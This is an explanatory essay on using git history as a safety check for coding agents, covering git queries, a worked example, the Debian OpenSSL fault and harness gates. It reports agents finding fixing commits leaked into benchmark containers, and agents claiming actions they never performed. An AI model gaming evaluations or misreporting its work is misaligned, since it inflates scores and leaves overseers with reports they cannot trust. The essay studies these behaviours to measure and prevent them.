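# Version control history as a safety signal for autonomous software agents

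## What version control records and how agents read it

Version control software keeps past versions of a set of files and records who made each change, when, and usually why. Programmers use it to work on the same code without overwriting one another's changes, and to undo changes that turn out badly. Git, which Linus Torvalds wrote in 2005 for the Linux kernel, is by far the most common version control system. In the last few years, coding agents have also begun adding to these records. These are programs in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code with little or no supervision. The record often contains the reason for a line that looks wrong or useless, and an agent that deletes the line without checking can bring back a bug that somebody fixed years ago. Whether agents should check first depends partly on what the record contains and how they can read it.

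### Repositories, commits and merges

A git project lives in a repository, a folder that holds the current files and the history of changes to them. Each recorded change is called a commit and has an author, a date, a message and an identifier, a long string of digits and letters that people usually shorten to the first seven characters. Each commit points to its parent, the commit before it, so a program can follow the history backwards. Comparing a commit with its parent gives a diff, which marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. An edited line appears as a removal and an addition. The message is free text. By convention, its first line is a short subject and the rest gives the reason for the change, but many messages just say "fix". Some end with trailers, "Key: value" lines that programs can search.

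A branch is a separate line of commits where someone can try a change without affecting the main version, and a merge brings the branch's changes back in. A revert is a new commit that undoes an earlier one by applying the opposite diff, so the history keeps both the mistake and its undoing. Git starts the revert's subject line with "Revert". Cloning a repository means copying it to another machine, normally with all of this history. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *Using Git with coding agents* that an agent can then explore the history with no extra network traffic.

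### The loop an agent works in

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent with an agent harness, a program that gives the model tools, typically a shell for running commands and ways to view and edit files. The harness first sends the model the task and a description of the tools. The model replies with some reasoning and a request, such as to print a file. The harness, which can block requests, runs this one, adds the output to the model's context (the text the model works from) and calls the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

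*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this scheme to encode the GitHub Copilot agent's work on 7,581 pull requests (proposals to merge a branch). Each turn of the loop is an optional thought followed by any number of actions with their results. In one example, Copilot runs an action labelled "View the last 3 commits to understand recent changes" while responding to a reviewer's comments.

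Apart from what it may retain from training on a public project, a model has only the history that the harness loads at the start or that the model retrieves itself. Retrieved history may be incomplete, because the full diffs of an old file can run to thousands of lines and harnesses cut long output. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness, built for its experiments, that keeps the beginning and end of long output and drops the middle, which in a long log may contain the relevant fix.

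### A delay that looks useless

Suppose a photo-storage service has a file called `uploads.py` with this function in it:

```python
def finish_upload(job):
    job.writer.close()
    time.sleep(0.2)
    index.register(job.path)
```

The function closes the uploaded file, waits 200 milliseconds and adds the file to an index. Nothing in the code explains the wait. When someone asks an agent to make the slow upload tests run faster, it deletes the wait and runs the tests, which pass and finish sooner. The edit is sensible given the code and test results the agent had.

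The delay is needed because `close()` returns before a background thread has finished writing the last data to disk. If the index reads the file too early, it records a size of zero. This is a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first, and it almost never shows on a test machine's fast disk. Mara, who wrote the function, found the fault in 2023 and added the delay. Tom removed it in September 2024 because it looked pointless. Six days later, Mara reverted his commit after zero-size files turned up again.

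All of that is in the repository. A log limited to the file lists it, newest first (the outputs here and below are invented, and trimmed):

```
$ git log --oneline -- uploads.py
d5186cb Retry start_upload after a timeout
e90b3fa Revert "Remove unneeded sleep in finish_upload"
b27e650 Remove unneeded sleep in finish_upload
8c41d7e Wait for flush before indexing uploads
3f9a1c2 Add upload worker
```

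An agent that ran this one command before editing would have in its context the news that somebody had already tried its edit and that somebody else had undone it. To get the reason it would need a second command, `git show`, which prints one commit's message and diff:

```
$ git show 8c41d7e
Author: Mara Lind    Date: 2023-05-17

    Wait for flush before indexing uploads

    close() returns before the flush thread has finished, so the
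    index sometimes recorded a file size of zero. 200 ms covers
    the slowest disk we run on. Fixes #212.

 def finish_upload(job):
     job.writer.close()
+    time.sleep(0.2)
     index.register(job.path)
```

The message explains why Mara added the delay in 2023, but the agent has to check the current code to find out whether the flush thread still exists and whether waiting for the thread itself would be a better fix than waiting a fixed time.

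### What each query returns, and what it misses

The log on a path worked well here because the file has five commits. If it had eight hundred, the three that matter would be hard to find. The log also stops at a rename unless the user adds `--follow`. Its short form lists only commit subjects, so a reader could miss that a commit called "Cleanup" had removed the delay.

The command `git log -L :finish_upload:uploads.py` prints every change to that one function as a series of diffs, back to its creation. In the example, it returns four commits and leaves out the unrelated retry. Git's detection of where the function begins and ends can be wrong, in which case the user can supply a pattern or a range of lines instead. Git's documentation says under *line range options* that the function or lines must exist in the version where the search starts. The search can therefore find a line deleted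 from a function that still exists, but it can find a fully deleted function only if the agent already knows of an older version to start from.

The other search, `git log -S`, looks for a piece of text anywhere in the project's past and returns the commits that changed how many times it occurs. Programmers call it the pickaxe. The Git project's own book demonstrates it on Git's source code, where a search for the constant `ZLIB_BUF_MAX` brings up just two commits, the one that introduced the constant and one that modified it. For the delay it returns exactly the story:

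```
$ git log --oneline -S'time.sleep(0.2)' -- uploads.py
e90b3fa Revert "Remove unneeded sleep in finish_upload"
b27e650 Remove unneeded sleep in finish_upload
8c41d7e Wait for flush before indexing uploads
```

The pickaxe counts occurrences, so it misses a commit that only moves the line within the file. Its results also depend on the search text. If Mara had later raised the delay to half a second, a search for `time.sleep(0.5)` would find that change but nothing earlier, while a search for `time.sleep` would miss the change because the count stayed the same. The related option `-G` matches a pattern against the changed lines themselves, so it catches such edits but returns more results.

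The best-known query is probably `git blame`. It prints the file as it stands and puts beside each line the commit that last changed it:

```
$ git blame -L 41,44 uploads.py
3f9a1c2 (Mara Lind 2023-02-06 41) def finish_upload(job):
3f9a1c2 (Mara Lind 2023-02-06 42)     job.writer.close()
e90b3fa (Mara Lind 2024-09-09 43)     time.sleep(0.2)
3f9a1c2 (Mara Lind 2023-02-06 44)     index.register(job.path)
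```

Blame labels the delay with the identifier of the revert, not the original fix, because the revert was the last commit to add the line. To find the reason for the delay, an agent has to trace the history from the revert to the removal, and then to the fix. Blame automatically follows a file through a rename, and according to later Git documentation it has options for lines that have moved between files.

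Blame looks up an origin for each line now in the file, so a deleted line does not appear in the output. During the six days in September 2024 when the delay was missing, blame on this function would have printed three lines, all from the commit that created the function in February 2023. The output would have shown neither Mara's fix nor Tom's removal, and an agent investigating why files had a size of zero might have concluded that nobody had changed the function since it was written. The Git manual page for blame warns about this and directs the user to diffs or the pickaxe.

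An agent can easily search for reverts with `git log --grep='^Revert' -- uploads.py`, which lists commits to that file whose message has a line beginning with "Revert". The search works only if developers habitually label their reverts this way. If Mara had retyped the line and committed it under the subject "Put the sleep back", the search would return nothing, though the pickaxe would still find her commit.

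The last tool, `git bisect`, searches by running the code instead of reading about it. It finds the source of a regression, a fault in behaviour that worked before. The user supplies a test, an old commit that passes it and a recent one that fails. Git then tests the commit halfway between, discards the half that can't contain the change that caused the fault, and repeats, so a thousand commits take about ten tests. A race condition can mislead it, since one lucky pass sends the search into the wrong half. Bisect also needs every version it tests to run. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* that the Linux kernel's guidelines require the kernel to build and run after every patch in a series for this reason. They used four existing methods to split 131 large agent-written patches into smaller commits, and between 20.6% and 37.4% of the resulting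 histories contained at least one version whose tests would not load. If a patch is left whole, bisect returns one commit that mixes several purposes, and somebody still has to work out which part caused the fault.

### How history goes missing

All of these queries assume that the history is there. Often it isn't, and git may give no obvious sign of the gap.

A shallow clone contains only the most recent commits, often just one. Automated build systems make shallow clones to save time. In a one-commit clone, the log for `uploads.py` shows at most that commit, and blame attributes every line to it, with only a caret before the commit identifier to show that the available history ends there. This is worse than an empty result because an agent could read it as evidence that the whole file is new. The command `git rev-parse --is-shallow-repository` shows whether the clone is shallow, and `git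 fetch --unshallow` retrieves the rest of the history if the network allows.

Many projects squash a branch's commits into one when they merge it. This keeps the log short but permanently removes detail from the main branch. If Mara had added the delay as the seventh of twelve commits on a branch, the main history might now hold only one large diff called "Upload improvements". If Tom's removal and Mara's revert had both happened on the same branch, they would have cancelled out in the squashed commit, leaving no trace of either in the main history. Even after an ordinary merge, the log for a path can omit such a pair, because by default it skips side branches that made no difference to the final file. The option `--full-history` includes them.

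Reformatting does less damage, and it mostly affects `git blame`. When a tool re-indents the file, `git blame` attributes every re-indented line, including the delay, to the commit "Apply formatter". The `-w` option ignores changes in spacing, and `--ignore-rev` skips a commit the user names, but an agent has to suspect the problem before it tries either.

People also rewrite history on purpose, using Git's tools to edit messages and combine or drop commits. Willison recommends that developers use agents for this work, and advises thinking of the result as "a deliberately authored story" rather than a permanent record of what happened. A tidy history may be easier for the next reader to follow, but it may also leave out the failed attempt that would have warned them.

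### What agents read without being asked

Some harnesses load a little history before the model does anything. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, collects the git status, which lists uncommitted changes, and summaries of the five latest commits before its first tool call, as Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, record in their study of how it traces bugs. The same limit of five appears in koda_core's *git.rs*, part of the source code of another agent. For the photo service, the opening context might look like this:

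```
Branch: main    Status: clean
71aa0de Update Danish translation
0cf93b8 Bump image library to 4.2
a6d20e7 Fix typo in settings page
5b8e914 Add dark theme to gallery
f03c77b Update contributor list
```

The five commits help with picking up yesterday's work but not with the delay, because they are the latest in the whole project, not in the file at hand. On a busy project, they may cover a single afternoon.

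Standing instructions about git don't necessarily lead agents to read the history. *Claude Code Default Git Instructions* (2026) contains the text that one version of Claude Code gave its model by default, as extracted by the GitHub user david-crespo. The text opens with rules for making commits, the first being to create them only when the user asks. Agents can read history on request. Willison starts sessions by telling the agent to look at recent changes, which leads it to run `git log`.

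It is harder to establish how often agents do so unprompted, because no one seems to have published the most relevant figure, the share of ordinary tasks in which an agent looks up the history of the code it is about to change. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides one of several related figures. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to have their agents' work logged. Commands to git and to GitHub's command-line program made up 10.5% of about two million tool calls. They cluster at the start of a stretch of work, when the agent is finding its way around, and at the end, when it commits and pushes. The count includes both reading and writing, and 12.6% of the users' prompts asked for git operations, so unprompted reading of old commits must make up less than 10.5% of tool calls.

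*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) classifies the actions in 143,209 benchmark attempts at programming tasks. One category, which includes `git diff`, `git status` and `git show`, accounts for 0.7% to 11.4% of actions in the configurations the paper tabulates. Of these three commands, only `git show` is mainly for looking at past commits. The other two mostly let an agent check its own unfinished edits. Much of the category seems to consist of such checks, since the share of attempts with one after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8% when the researchers raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from the lowest setting to the highest they tested.

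Gupta and colleagues come closest to directly observing agents read history unprompted, thanks to a flaw in a benchmark. The public test environments of SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks, contained later commits, including the real fix for each task (future-commit leakage). Without being told to look at history, GPT-5.4 displayed the fixing commit and solved the task in 5.33% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 4.67%. For several other models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.2, the figure was zero. These figures are lower bounds on history reading because they exclude unsolved tasks and views of any other commit. Even so, the differences between models suggest that reading history is currently a behavior of particular models more than a general trait of coding agents.

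Benchmarks can't show how often agents would naturally read the history, because benchmark designers increasingly block access to it to stop agents from finding the fixes there. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes test runs that forbid `git log` and `git show`. For agents that can't be configured to obey, an otherwise successful run counts as a failure if either command appears in it. The default set-up in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) replaces the history with a single commit. The same paper describes a case where the history was still available, and an agent that had been told a bug was a regression searched the log for the issue number, unprompted, and found the original fix. The paper calls this reasonable and says any developer would have done the same.

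Measuring how often agents read history before editing code now looks feasible. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) gathers 635,886 sessions of agents working on GitHub's own servers for 40,565 public repositories, with the arguments and results of 28 million tool calls. Developers set the tasks as part of their real work, and the collection includes failures. The published analysis sorts calls into broad groups (39.9% are file operations and 37.4% shell commands) and gives no rate for history reading. A researcher could count how many of the sessions that changed existing code ran a log or blame on the affected file, or looked at an old commit of it, before the first edit. The researcher would need to exclude sessions whose prompt asked for history and check how much history each working copy held. The result would also describe essentially one product, since Copilot's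 agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded runs.

An agent sent to speed up the upload tests may well delete the delay, even though two commands would show it the warning. The project could require the agent to check the log, blame and revert records for the affected code before each edit; Gupta and colleagues tried a prompt that orders roughly this for every file. Model developers could train agents to check the history when it is likely to help, and to weigh what they find. Maintainers could stop relying on old messages, state outright that the delay must stay, and have the harness or a test enforce it even if the agent reads nothing. Or everyone could leave the decision to the agent, on the view that the present code and its tests are better guides than the past. The right choice depends on how accurate the record is, whether reading it leads to better changes and how much extra work that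 takes, whether agents obey what they read, and whether anyone can be sure that the record is authentic.

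## The case for requiring a history check before every edit

In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagines two reformers who come to a fence across a road. One sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. The other refuses, but says he may allow it once the first can explain what the fence is for. Programmers call this principle Chesterton's fence and apply it to odd-looking code. Brief, a company that sells software for recording the reasons behind decisions, argues in *Chesterton's fence* that the principle is more about the burden of proof than about caution. Brief thinks most fences are obsolete, but says that whoever wants to remove one must first find its purpose and explain why it no longer applies, because not seeing a purpose is weak evidence that there is none.

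For a coding agent, going away to find out means checking the log, blame and revert records first (a history check).

### The argument

The case for making the check compulsory has four premises:

1. Some code exists for reasons that its text does not show.
2. An agent starts each session without memory of earlier ones.
3. Tests cover only some of those reasons.
4. A lookup is cheap beside a failure in production.

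The 200-millisecond delay in `uploads.py` is an example of such code. Human programmers can fill in some of the missing explanations from memory. In Delan's example from *your AI coding agent keeps re-making the bug you already fixed*, someone on the team recalls that they tried this in March. A new agent session has only the current files. tianpan.co's *What You Deleted Is Invisible to Your Coding Agent* describes an agent that recreates a module the morning after the team deleted it, because the project seems to lack one. The essay says agents also bring back things such as dependencies the team has migrated away from and flaky tests it has dropped, and "simplify" away guards that one customer's data needs. These are one writer's observations, without counts. Some tools now save notes between sessions, which weakens the premise that agents lack memory, though the notes cover only what agents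 chose to save.

Brief argues that tests encode only the behavior that somebody thought to write down. A strange line of code may exist because of a clause in a customer's contract, and a developer who hasn't heard of the clause won't write a test for it. But the same objection applies to commit messages. In tianpan.co's example, the commit message records the removal of an "unused payment idempotency layer" (code that stops a customer from being charged twice), but the incident that led to the layer is recorded only in chat and a postmortem. So the argument needs a fifth premise, which its supporters tend to leave unstated: the history often contains reasons that the code and the tests lack.

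The premise about cost can hold even if checks rarely prevent failures. If a check costs ten cents and a production failure costs $5,000, the check pays for itself by preventing one failure in 50,000 edits. Those figures are only illustrative, and the true costs and benefits would have to be measured. The chance that a check prevents a failure is the product of the probabilities that the edit touches code with a hidden reason, that the history reveals the reason, and that the agent acts on it. In a project where every commit message is just "fix", the second probability is close to zero, so even a very cheap check would not be worth its cost.

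An agent should check the history before every edit, because checking only when it has doubts wouldn't protect against misplaced confidence, which is the danger here. If the code doesn't show why a line is there, the agent can't tell from the code alone whether that line needs checking. Left to choose, it would probably look up code that seems strange and skip code that seems plainly useless. Tom's removal of the delay was this kind of mistake.

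### The Debian OpenSSL fault

In 2006 Debian, a Linux distribution, introduced a fault into its copy of OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption. OpenSSL makes secret keys from random numbers, which it generates using an entropy pool, a store of unpredictable data. Two functions in `md_rand.c` contained the same line, `MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`, which mixes the contents of a buffer into the pool. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) explains that the line was essential in the function that feeds data to the pool. In the function that hands out random bytes, it mixed in whatever the caller's buffer already contained, and often the program had not yet put anything there. Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, warns about any use of such uninitialized memory, so people testing programs that used OpenSSL got many warnings.

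A user reported the warnings on April 19, 2006, in the Debian bug report *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006). On May 1, the package's maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, wrote to the openssl-dev mailing list. He quoted the two lines without naming the functions they were in and proposed commenting both out. He admitted he had "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator), beyond a possible loss of some entropy.

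Two people gave substantive replies. One was Ulf Möller, who wrote from an openssl.org address, according to *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008). Möller thought that uninitialized data held little entropy and wrote, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." The other person had compiled OpenSSL with an existing option, `-DPURIFY`, and seen no warnings. That option switches off only the harmless line, so the reply included a safe fix, but its writer still agreed with the removal.

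Roeckx (2006) described the change in the upload notice as "Don't add uninitialised data to the random number generator". At first it had no effect, because it altered a copy of the file that Debian did not compile. A later version moved the edited file "to the right place", which activated the fault (Kinkhorst, 2008, *DSA 1571 vulnerability first introduced in 0.9.8c-1*). Debian uploaded that version on September 17, 2006, and disclosed the problem on May 13, 2008, in the advisory *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008).

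Without the essential line, the only input to the pool that was even slightly unpredictable was the process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program. The program that creates keys for SSH, the standard system for logging in to remote machines, could therefore produce only 32,767 different keys of a given type and size. An attacker could generate and try them all. Edge (2008) reports in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* that Debian suspended key-based logins to its own machines and reset every password. Machines that had never run Debian were also at risk if a user had copied a weak key to them.

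The case supports the premise about tests. Cox, answering a reader, could not think of a plausible test that would have found the fault, because the output of any single process still looked random. Something looked wrong only when two processes produced the same output. Another reader suggested generating 100,000 keys and looking at the statistics, which probably would have worked, but few people would think to write that test before they knew about the fault.

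### What a history check would have found

It is less clear that the Debian case supports the check itself. OpenSSL's log for `md_rand.c` is still public, and none of its messages from February 1999 up to the Debian patch explains the essential `MD_Update` line. One from April 1999 reads only "Message digest stuff". That commit may have given the line its final form, since `MD_Update` is a message digest call.

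The closest thing to an explanation is a message from January 14, 2000, in which Bodo Möller restores the practice of seeding the generator with more bytes than the program had read from the system's random source, adding "just don't pretend it contains entropy". This shows that the developers mixed in leftover memory on purpose but didn't rely on it for randomness. Roeckx seems to have believed that both lines existed only to add leftover memory, and someone who believed that could have taken the message as further evidence that the lines were safe to remove.

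A message from the day before, in which Ulf Möller introduces `RAND_add()`, would have been more useful. The function seeds the generator and takes an estimate of how much entropy the data contains. A reader who knew that one of the two lines did the work of `RAND_add()` would have had good reason to stop, but that knowledge comes from the surrounding code, not the log. The log also shows that Möller, who favored removing the lines in 2006, had himself added `RAND_add()` in 2000. Asking the author is the natural next step when a commit message is unclear, but Roeckx in effect did that and got the wrong answer.

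The right answer was available outside the repository. In May 2003, someone asked about the same warnings on Valgrind's mailing list, and Crispin F. (2003) replied that they were a known OpenSSL problem caused by code in `md_rand.c`, under the word PURIFY. An entry in OpenSSL's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the same advice, but it mentions a release that came out after the Debian patch.

So a rule that only required Roeckx to read the file's log would probably not have prevented the fault. Chesterton's rule is stricter, and Roeckx's own message shows that he had not met it. Ben Laurie of OpenSSL complained in *The perils of security tools*, "Clearly they had not understood the bug before fixing it." Roeckx did ask the experts before acting, which is more than most proposals would require of an agent. But nobody stated what each line did in its own function, which would have let someone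 else compare the statement with the code.

Cox thinks that naming the functions in the email might have helped, and that an OpenSSL developer would likely have caught the mistake in a side-by-side diff. Hudson's experience, described in *The actual change* (2008), makes the second claim doubtful. Hudson, who had handled vulnerability responses for another company's security software, read the patch after the disclosure and still missed the difference at first, because a diff of two identical lines doesn't show how much the surrounding code differs.

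The history would be much more useful to somebody who proposed the same edit today. Debian's changelog now has a May 2008 entry, "Re-introducing seeding of the random number generator". In 2007, a check of Debian's records would have turned up only Roeckx's sincere but wrong description of the change. A history check is better at stopping people from repeating a known mistake than at stopping the original one, unless whoever wrote the code recorded the reason at the start, as Mara did.

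### Instructions, tools and gates

A project can impose the check in roughly three ways. The simplest is a sentence in a context file, a file of written instructions for coding agents that sits in the repository under a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md:

```
Before you change or delete existing lines, run git log -L on them.
In the commit message, name the commit that added them and its reason.
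```

This takes a minute to set up and works with any agent that reads the file. But it doesn't verify that the check happened, so the agent may skip it or report one it never made. Explyt, which makes a coding agent, warns that agents report actions they never completed and advises developers to confirm such claims independently of the chat transcript. For a history check, developers can look at the harness's record of the commands it ran.

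A project can also give the agent a dedicated tool, such as `prior_attempts` in Delan's open-source program Selvedge. Agents log each change and the reasoning behind it in a small database beside the code. Before a later edit, an agent calls `prior_attempts` with the name of the thing it wants to change and gets back the earlier changes, with their reasoning and outcomes. In Delan's sample output, a query about the database column `users.email` shows that an agent renamed the column on March 14 and that the change was reverted three days later because a nightly billing job depended on the old name. After seeing this, the agent that made the query doesn't rename the column.

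The tool uses no language model and infers outcomes from timing. If someone adds something and soon removes it, the tool labels the addition as tried and pulled back. Timing alone can't show that a billing job broke, so an agent or a person must have logged that part of the sample. By default, the tool returns only inferences it rates as high-confidence, because Delan expects agents to start ignoring a tool that gives false warnings. Delan reasons that an agent can recover from an empty result but not from a wrong one.

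I doubt that an empty result is so harmless in a safety check, partly because of a problem Delan describes with file paths. Earlier versions could store one function under two spellings of its path, so a search under one spelling missed changes logged under the other. Delan fixed this before releasing the tool, reasoning that an agent that finds nothing "proceeds confidently". Searches can still miss changes because the database contains only what somebody has logged in it. Mara's 2023 commit, for example, would be missing unless someone had copied it in. Delan also describes the tool as something agents call before they edit, but only a line in the instructions requires this, and Selvedge does not block an edit if the agent skips the call.

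Blocking requires the harness. A gate might work like this:

```
when the agent requests an edit:
    find the existing lines that the edit changes or deletes
    if the clone is shallow:
        block, and ask for the full history
    if no history query in this session covered those lines:
        block, and return the command to run
    if the agent has not named a commit that touched those lines,
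    with a reason for the edit:
        block, and ask for both
    allow the edit, and save the query, its output and the reason
```

The harness could also run the query itself and add the result to the model's context, which saves a step and prevents the agent from choosing a query that returns nothing. Either way, an agent with a shell can change a file without the editing tool, for instance with `sed`, so the harness would have to compare files before and after each command or repeat the check when the agent commits. It would also have to make sure that the model received all of any long output, or at least the part about the affected lines.

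A gate of this kind can verify that a query ran, that it covered the right lines and that its output reached the model. It can also check that the commit the agent names exists and touched those lines. It cannot verify that the model gave the result any weight. A model, like a person under deadline, can write a plausible reason for an edit it had already decided to make. The written reason is still useful because a reviewer can compare it with the code. For the Debian patch, an honest entry would have read something like "this line adds the caller's data to the pool; removing it because the data may be uninitialized", and the obvious question for a reviewer would have been what other data passes through that line.

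### What teams use now

Companies have built tools that give agents access to history, but the published accounts describe using them as optional. The fullest account is JetBrains' *How We Taught AI Agents to See the Bigger Picture*, which describes an internal tool called CommitAtlas. The team behind TeamCity, JetBrains' build server, had asked an agent to move several classes from an old database interface to a new one. The code worked and passed its tests, but the agent had kept the old error handling and structure around the new calls because it had copied what it saw most often in the project. The agent did better when the team gave it examples of migrations that reviewers had accepted. It also did better with a written set of rules drawn from those migrations, after which merge requests passed review "with far fewer comments".

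CommitAtlas automates that work. It imports commits into a database, has a language model describe each one from its message and diff, and answers questions such as how to migrate from one interface to another. It favors recent accepted changes over the most common pattern. Its answers can include links to the original commits, so an agent or reviewer can check the model's descriptions against them.

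JetBrains reports that agents using CommitAtlas tend to understand a project faster, follow its conventions more closely and have fewer pull requests rejected. It gives no figures and no comparison with agents that worked on the same tasks without the tool. The report is evidence that an experienced team found history worth indexing. It offers little evidence about hidden reasons for old code, because CommitAtlas mostly helps an agent learn how the team writes new code. Augment Code, another vendor, comes closer to Chesterton's question. In *Context Engine. Now with full Commit history*, Giuliani suggests sample queries for its history feature, including one about why somebody added a particular payment flag.

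### Narrower triggers

If checking the history before every edit takes too many resources or might make agents too timid, a project could require a check only where a mistake is likely or would be serious.

Deletions are the obvious trigger to start with, and commenting a line out should count as deleting it. This trigger would have caught both Tom's commit and the Debian patch. It would miss an agent that cut the delay from 200 milliseconds to 20, so it should probably cover changed constants too. It would also miss most of tianpan.co's examples, in which the agent adds back something the team removed. To catch those, the harness would need to search the history for the name of each new function or dependency, which the pickaxe can do.

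A project could instead list its sensitive directories, such as those for encryption, login and payments. Any such list would include OpenSSL's `crypto/rand` but probably not `uploads.py`, and somebody has to keep it current. Because the list covers only a small amount of code, the project can respond more strongly to edits there. Cox was surprised that Debian had no engineer whose job was to understand security-critical packages and vet local changes to them. A project could send edits in listed directories to such an engineer, as well as running a history query.

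The most selective trigger is a past revert. If someone has already removed a line and someone else has put it back, a second removal deserves suspicion. The harness can check for this without using the model, by running blame on the affected lines and checking whether any of the resulting commits is a revert. In the photo service, blame on the delay returns Mara's revert. The Debian patch would have passed this check, because the log records no earlier removal of that line.

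OpenSSL's log for `md_rand.c` contains reverts that a search for the word "Revert" would miss. Two commit messages from 2008 begin with the word, but Bodo Möller wrote "re-enable" in a January 2000 message, and an October 1999 commit restores a condition that someone had commented out "with no apparent reason". A harness could catch more of these by comparing diffs to find lines that disappeared and later came back.

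## The case for training agents to use history

A compulsory check can become a formality, because a gate can't make an agent weigh what it reads. The alternative is to train the model to look at the history when it is likely to matter, choose the right query, and tell when the record is wrong.

A fixed rule can't supply that judgment, because the amount of history worth reading depends on the change. An agent correcting a typo on a settings page doesn't need to read eight hundred commits, but one about to delete the delay in `uploads.py` should check the history and keep reading past the first commit it finds.

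In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues found that version control history can both help and mislead agents. Four of the six models they tested repaired more faults when given histories in which another model had split a large patch into small commits and written a message for each. The agents used the diffs and messages to work out which behavior a repair should preserve. In one attempt, however, an agent kept reconsidering a correct repair because it conflicted with a misleading message. The paper leaves open how agents can "actively use software history to make better development decisions". Its findings suggest training agents on tasks that mix useful and misleading history, so that an agent gains nothing by ignoring every message or by believing every message.

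Training agents to use history would probably involve reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. This can teach working habits that are not directly rewarded. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding model on about 1,500 invented tasks and rewarded it for passing hidden tests. The model ran some check on its own work in 53.4% of its attempts at a standard benchmark before training and in 94.3% afterwards. If consulting the history helped agents pass, the same process should teach them to consult it.

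### How the answer gets into the container

The main obstacle is that most training and test tasks come from bugs that developers have already fixed in real projects. The task builder takes the project back to the commit just before the fix (the base commit), gives the agent the bug report, and scores its patch with the tests that the developers added. Going back to an old commit does not delete the later ones, so the project's history still contains the fix.

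Suppose someone builds a task from the zero-size files that turned up in the photo service in September 2024. The base commit is Tom's removal of the delay, and the fix is the revert that Mara made six days later:

```
$ git checkout -q b27e650
$ git log --oneline -- uploads.py
b27e650 Remove unneeded sleep in finish_upload
8c41d7e Wait for flush before indexing uploads
3f9a1c2 Add upload worker

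$ git log --oneline --all -- uploads.py
d5186cb Retry start_upload after a timeout
e90b3fa Revert "Remove unneeded sleep in finish_upload"
b27e650 Remove unneeded sleep in finish_upload
8c41d7e Wait for flush before indexing uploads
3f9a1c2 Add upload worker
```

The checkout changed the files and moved `HEAD`, Git's pointer to the current commit. The main branch didn't move, and its history still includes the revert. A plain log starts at `HEAD` and follows parent commits back, so it leaves out the revert and the history looks clean. With `--all`, the log starts from every branch and tag, so it includes the revert, and a single `git show` can then display the fix.

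Deleting the branches and tags doesn't fully solve this, because Git keeps commits on disk for a while after the last branch leading to them is gone. Their identifiers may still be in the reflog, a local record of where each branch has pointed, and `git fsck --lost-found` lists commits that nothing leads to.

Benchmark builders can leave fixes in a repository's history even when they have tried to remove them. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found this when they inspected the containers of SWE-bench-Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in languages other than Python. The code that built the containers removed later commits only from Python projects. For other projects, it removed the link to the original GitHub repository but left every commit already on disk. An agent could take a pull request number from the task description, search the log for it and open the fix.

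### What the leak is worth

Gupta and colleagues made the fullest measurement, running 13 models on SWE-Bench-Pro in both the original, leaky containers and sanitized ones. The sanitized containers had the same files, but the researchers had removed all remotes, branches and tags and created a single new branch ending at the base commit. Pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, fell clearly for three models: Claude Opus 4.6 from 57.45% to 50.58%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 53.67% to 50.01%, and GPT-5.4 from 59.90% to 56.58%. Changes for the other ten ranged from a loss of 1.12 points to a gain of 0.61, which the researchers attribute to ordinary variation between runs.

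Opus 4.6's loss was about two points larger than the share of tasks in which it displayed the fixing commit and went on to succeed, probably because an agent can also pick up the fix from `git log -p`, a merge or a neighboring commit. GPT-5.4's loss was about two points smaller than its share, since a model that looks up the answer may have been able to solve the task anyway.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 300 multilingual tasks with eight models and a single harness, OpenClaw. After they removed the later commits, no model scored higher than before. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. They ran each configuration only once, and 2.0 points is six tasks, so the smaller drops could be noise, but noise is less likely to explain Opus 4.7's loss of 24 tasks.

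The leak grows when someone tells the agent to look. Gupta and colleagues also tested four Qwen models with the prompt that orders a log and a blame before every edit:

| Model | Original containers | Original, with the order to read history | Sanitized, without the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 64.51% | 43.39% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51.40% | 66.81% | 49.68% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.44% | 55.51% | 47.68% |
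| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 46.70% | 48.91% | 45.22% |

The 15-point gain for Qwen3.6 27B in the middle column does not strongly support compulsory history checks, because the prompt also told the agents to search for every symbol named in the task using `git log -S` with the `--all` option, which includes the later commits in the search. The researchers wanted to see how far the leak could inflate scores, and the prompt served that purpose. They report no run with the same instruction in sanitized containers, which would show whether reading the past helped.

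Qwen3-Coder Next lost more than 14 points in the sanitized containers, twice as much as Opus 4.6, even though it had not been told to read the history. A model can evidently have a strong habit of looking through commits without being instructed to, and its benchmark score can depend on that habit.

### Deleting everything, or only the future

The simplest remedy is to delete the whole history, as the standard harness in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* does. This removes every later commit without the builder having to think about tags or reflogs. But it also removes every earlier commit, which an agent can use, as one of the paper's case studies shows.

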